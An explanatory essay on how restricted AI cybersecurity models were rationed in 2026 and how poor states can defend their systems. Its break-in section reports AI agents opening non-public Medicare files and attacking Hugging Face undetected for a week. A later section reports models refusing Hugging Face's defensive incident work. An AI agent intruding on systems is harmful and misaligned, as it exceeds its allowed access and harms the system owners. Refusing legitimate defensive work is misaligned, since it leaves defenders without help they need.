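A small firm can usually subscribe to a leading AI model on the day it goes on sale. In 2026, however, Anthropic and OpenAI kept their strongest cybersecurity models off general sale, so a buyer needed the developer's approval as well as money. Governments had good reason to want these models, because their tax collection, payments and public records run on software, and an intruder could steal money, stop services or read confidential plans.

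### Who got the strongest models

These models can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. According to Computer Weekly's *AI cyber attack threatens global financial crisis, warns International Monetary Fund*, the Institute worried most that "more models with these capabilities will be developed". By September, OpenAI had concluded that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

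Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April to the members of Project Glasswing, a programme for securing widely used software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists launch partners such as Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in free use. The model's price was $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) it read and $125 per million it wrote.

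In June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It didn't name them, but Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* repeats a list of countries that the Financial Times got from an unnamed source. The countries are Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, India and nine European countries. None is a low-income country, and only India is not a high-income one, though the list may be incomplete.

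The selection criteria favoured large suppliers. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Unlike Microsoft, the tax office of a country with 15 million people can't reach that scale, even if a break-in would bankrupt the country. Choosing partners this way may protect the most people when places are limited, but it leaves small countries dependent on the companies whose software they buy.

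OpenAI revealed less about who got access to Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that Astra's advanced cyber capabilities would go first to a small group of "alpha testers". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reports that the group included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted-access programme, and that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a poor state or one of its suppliers was among them. In June, OpenAI had named European Union bodies and six national governments as trusted-access partners: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea.

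Access has since become easier and cheaper. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October, lets any organisation with a paid plan apply to use Mythos models for defence. The organisation must prove its identity, describe its security work and meet conditions such as replacing its access keys at least every seven days. Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives starting prices of $8 and $40 per million tokens, 68% less than Mythos Preview cost in April.

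A central bank in a poor country can thus apply for access that its country probably could not get in June. To simulate attacks on its own systems, it needs a named team and evidence of the team's skill, such as professional certificates or an internal test report. For the most dangerous tests of power grids or transfers between banks, Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. A ministry with one part-time security officer may be unable to name a team, even if it can pay for the model.

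### Repairs that protect everybody

A state can benefit from these models without using them. By June, the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. When Microsoft or the Linux developers fix one, a ministry in Niger can install the same patch as a bank in New York.

For example, OpenAI used a restricted model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to find a serious flaw in Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI's researchers confirmed the flaw and told Google, which fixed it (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). A Chrome user in Chad gets the fix when her browser updates. She doesn't need to know that the flaw existed, much as an index fund holder doesn't need to know why a share price is accurate.

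Many poor states also depend on open-source software, which is free but often has few maintainers. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) cites research which found that in 94% of the widely used open-source projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of a year's new code. OpenAI now pays security researchers to help such projects. In August Anthropic offered $35 million in credits for similar work (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026).

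Both companies also supply their models to security firms. A customer of such a firm might receive a warning or a suggested fix produced by Mythos, but can't give the model instructions. This is safer than direct access because the customer can't ask the model how to attack somebody. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a similar arrangement. A poor state that already buys from one of these firms gets some of the benefit, but it has to keep paying and trust work it may not be able to judge.

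### Late repairs and unusual systems

A published repair also helps attackers. They can compare the software before and after the change, find the flaw, and attack anyone who hasn't installed the repair yet. If attackers need *a* days to prepare this attack and a state takes *D* days to install the repair, the state is exposed to it for *D* − *a* days, or not at all if *D* is less than *a*.

| Time the state takes | Days exposed if attackers need 30 days | Days exposed if attackers need 2 days |
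|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0 | 5 |
| 45 days | 15 | 43 |

These invented numbers show why AI can hurt a slow state even if the state gets no slower. A firm that adopts a rival's method after a fixed delay usually loses a little growth once, but the same delay in installing repairs does a state more harm as attackers speed up. Republic World's *IMF Warns AI-Driven Cyber Threats Could Destabilise Global Financial Markets* reports the International Monetary Fund's view that attackers often find and exploit flaws faster than defenders repair them. The Fund also expects developing economies to be disproportionately exposed, because attackers may look for the weakest defences.

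The delay may also grow. Suppose a ministry receives 30 repairs a month and its technicians can test and install 20. After a year, 120 repairs are waiting, and if the technicians work through them in order, a new one waits six months. They can install the most urgent repairs first, and many phones and browsers update themselves, but old machines and software that the ministry has altered often need testing by hand. Anthropic and OpenAI both say that the main difficulty is now repairing flaws rather than finding them, so a state with few technicians lacks the resource that is now scarcest.

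The World Bank's *Finance and Prosperity 2025* measures part of this gap, according to *World Bank reports high cyber risks in emerging economies* (2026), an article in the Ghanaian newspaper the New Statesman. Among emerging and developing economies with the highest financial-sector risks, 77% have weak cybersecurity capacity, compared with 12% of high-income countries. The comparison probably overstates the general difference between rich and poor countries, because the first figure covers only the riskiest of the poorer economies. However, a successful attack on the banks would do the most damage in those economies.

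Published fixes also don't help with software that nobody else uses. A ministry may pay pensions with a program that a local contractor wrote fifteen years ago. No Glasswing partner will search it for flaws, and the contractor may have gone out of business. Attackers can't easily study code they have never seen, which gives the program some protection, but the International Monetary Fund expects this kind of protection to weaken as AI improves and private code leaks.

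The ministry could search the program for flaws itself once a good enough model is available to everyone. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. The first Glasswing partners would then have had roughly 8 to 14 months to look for flaws before such models became common. A ministry that waited for general release would get its model at the same time as criminals. Even if open-weight models are only four months behind the best closed ones, others may use those months to repair their systems while the ministry is unable to repair its own.

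### Learning of a break-in from the developer

Rich states have trouble noticing AI agents in their systems too. Australia had a trusted-access partnership with OpenAI and was on the Financial Times list of Glasswing countries. Yet its government reportedly learned from an AI developer, months afterwards, that an agent had opened non-public files through the portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. A strong model doesn't help much if nobody uses it to watch the system that an agent enters.

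The developer may not know at first either. Forlini reports that OpenAI took a week to discover its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A poor state that can't detect such an intrusion has to rely on the developer to find it, work out whose files the agent opened and tell the right official.

### Access that another government can end

A state that gets approval for a restricted model can lose it through no fault of its own. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, the company had to switch both models off for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the order on 1 July, and a set of American organisations were the first to regain access to Mythos 5.

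Few institutions depended on the models yet, because Fable 5 had been public for less than a week and only vetted partners had Mythos 5. But the Atlantic Council's *When the plug gets pulled*, an essay on what the order means for Africa, compares the order with American rules of the 1990s that treated strong encryption as a weapon. Under those rules, American companies sold weaker security products abroad or left foreign markets. The European Union negotiated better terms for its members, and African countries benefited only later. If the United States made such controls permanent for AI, foreign governments might again get weaker products.

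### Who owns the computers

A state needs computers to run its own AI, and most poor countries have few. Vota (2026) writes in *Borrow the Ceiling While Building Africa’s Artificial Intelligence Floor* that the United States and China operate more than 90% of the world's usable AI computing capacity, while more than 150 countries have almost none. Africa has about 18% of the world's people but less than 1% of its data-centre capacity.

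Owning computers matters less than these figures suggest as long as a state can rent them. A health ministry that uses a model hosted in Virginia may get the same answers as one that owns a data centre. But a country that rents everything lacks the owner's power to decide who can use the machines when they are scarce, to collect the rent, and to tax or regulate the companies that depend on them.

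Many people can't use rented AI either. Global Voices' *A lack of electricity and internet access hinders AI adoption* (2026) reports that almost 600 million Africans, or 43% of the population, had no electricity in 2025. In parts of the region an internet connection costs more than a quarter of a monthly salary.

### What poor states can use instead

A downloaded open-weight model keeps working even if a foreign government later decides to restrict access to AI. It can also help with defensive work that other models refuse. When Hugging Face was dealing with the attack by OpenAI's agents, it first tried Anthropic's models, but they refused because the work looked like hacking, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

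African developers already build on such models. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) describes Sunflower, a Ugandan language model based on Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen 3. For newer work, its developer switched to Google's open-weight Gemma, partly because Gemma needs less computing power and can run on phones. Being able to switch gives a small country some protection against any one supplier. But either company might not publish its next model, and a model that is good at Ugandan languages won't necessarily be good at finding security flaws.

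States could also share the cost of a security team, as credit unions can with AI staff. The team would be especially useful if several states ran the same customs software, because one search for flaws could then protect them all. But each state would have to show its weaknesses to people who also work for its neighbours, some of which may be rivals. States would therefore agree more easily to share a team that repairs commercial software than one that inspects their defence ministries.

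Larger pools take longer to build. The Atlantic Council essay notes that 54 African states endorsed a declaration in 2025 that made computing infrastructure a priority, but estimates that continental AI capacity could take five to ten years. It therefore argues that joint negotiation with the United States and AI companies is more urgent. Negotiating would be quicker than building data centres, but African states would have less to bargain with than the European Union had in the 1990s. The essay says they have little AI infrastructure to offer or withhold.

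Some poor states have minerals that foreign manufacturers need, and they could ask for access to restricted models in return. This works best for a state with few competitors, since in Mohseni's model, suppliers of the same thing undercut one another until they gain almost nothing. States may also benefit from competition between China and the United States for users. Munga argues that African developers choose Chinese models because they are practical and affordable, and would consider American models that suited them equally well. A government could use that rivalry to get lower prices, or training for its technicians. Threatening to switch suppliers is less useful if both countries reserve their best cyber models for close allies.

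An ally with access to a restricted model could search a poor state's systems for flaws on the state's behalf. The state would learn about the flaws without needing the model or experts of its own, but the ally might keep some of them secret for its own spies to use. A state might reasonably accept this risk for its hospitals but not for its foreign ministry.

A poor state can copy another country's cybersecurity laws more easily than its AI defences. It could adopt the same deadline for banks to install urgent security updates, or require AI developers to report break-ins within a few days. Neither law requires the state to have AI, but the state would need inspectors to enforce the first, and banks would need technicians to meet the deadline. The second may be hard to enforce against a company with no office or income in the country, although the company might comply if larger markets already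 required the same reports.

A law that requires AI companies to keep their servers in the country would offer less protection than it seems to. According to the Atlantic Council essay, American export rules can apply to an American company's technology wherever its servers are. The law could also deprive small markets of useful services, because a local data centre might not pay for itself there.

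### Does it pay to adopt AI late?

Latecomers can save a lot of money. Nairametrics' *Why Africa doesn't need to build frontier AI models first* (2026) quotes Mustafa Ehsan, whose firm tracks AI prices. He calculates that work costing a Nigerian startup about $1,750 a month on a premium American model would cost about $21 on one of the cheapest capable alternatives. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, he says, and others often overtake it within months. A poor country that tried to build one would spend scarce money on something it could soon rent or download for much less.

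A poor state may not need a leading model. According to ICTworks' *Small Models and Smartphones Beat Sovereign AI GPU Clusters*, a small model trained on well-chosen data can do better on a specific task than a general model more than twenty times its size, at about a thousandth of the cost. A health service could use one to help nurses decide which patients to test for tuberculosis. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* argues that heavily indebted governments should help businesses adopt existing AI instead of funding their own AI industries.

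But a latecomer can skip only the costs that somebody else has already paid. Another country's power stations don't electrify a village in Niger. According to figures from the telecoms association GSMA, cited by ICTworks, 24% of Africans owned a smartphone in 2024, compared with 56% of people worldwide. A basic phone cost $39 in sub-Saharan Africa, which was 87% of a month's income for the poorest fifth of the continent's people. Cheaper models help these people very little until they have a phone and a way to charge it. Similarly, being able to rent Mythos helps a ministry very little if it has nobody to install the repairs.

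Waiting also works better for some tasks than for others. A tuberculosis model that arrives two years late will be cheaper and probably better. Patients who could have benefited earlier will have lost out, but advances in AI will not have made the disease harder to treat. If a ministry waits two years to search its pension software for vulnerabilities, an attacker with a better model may search it first.
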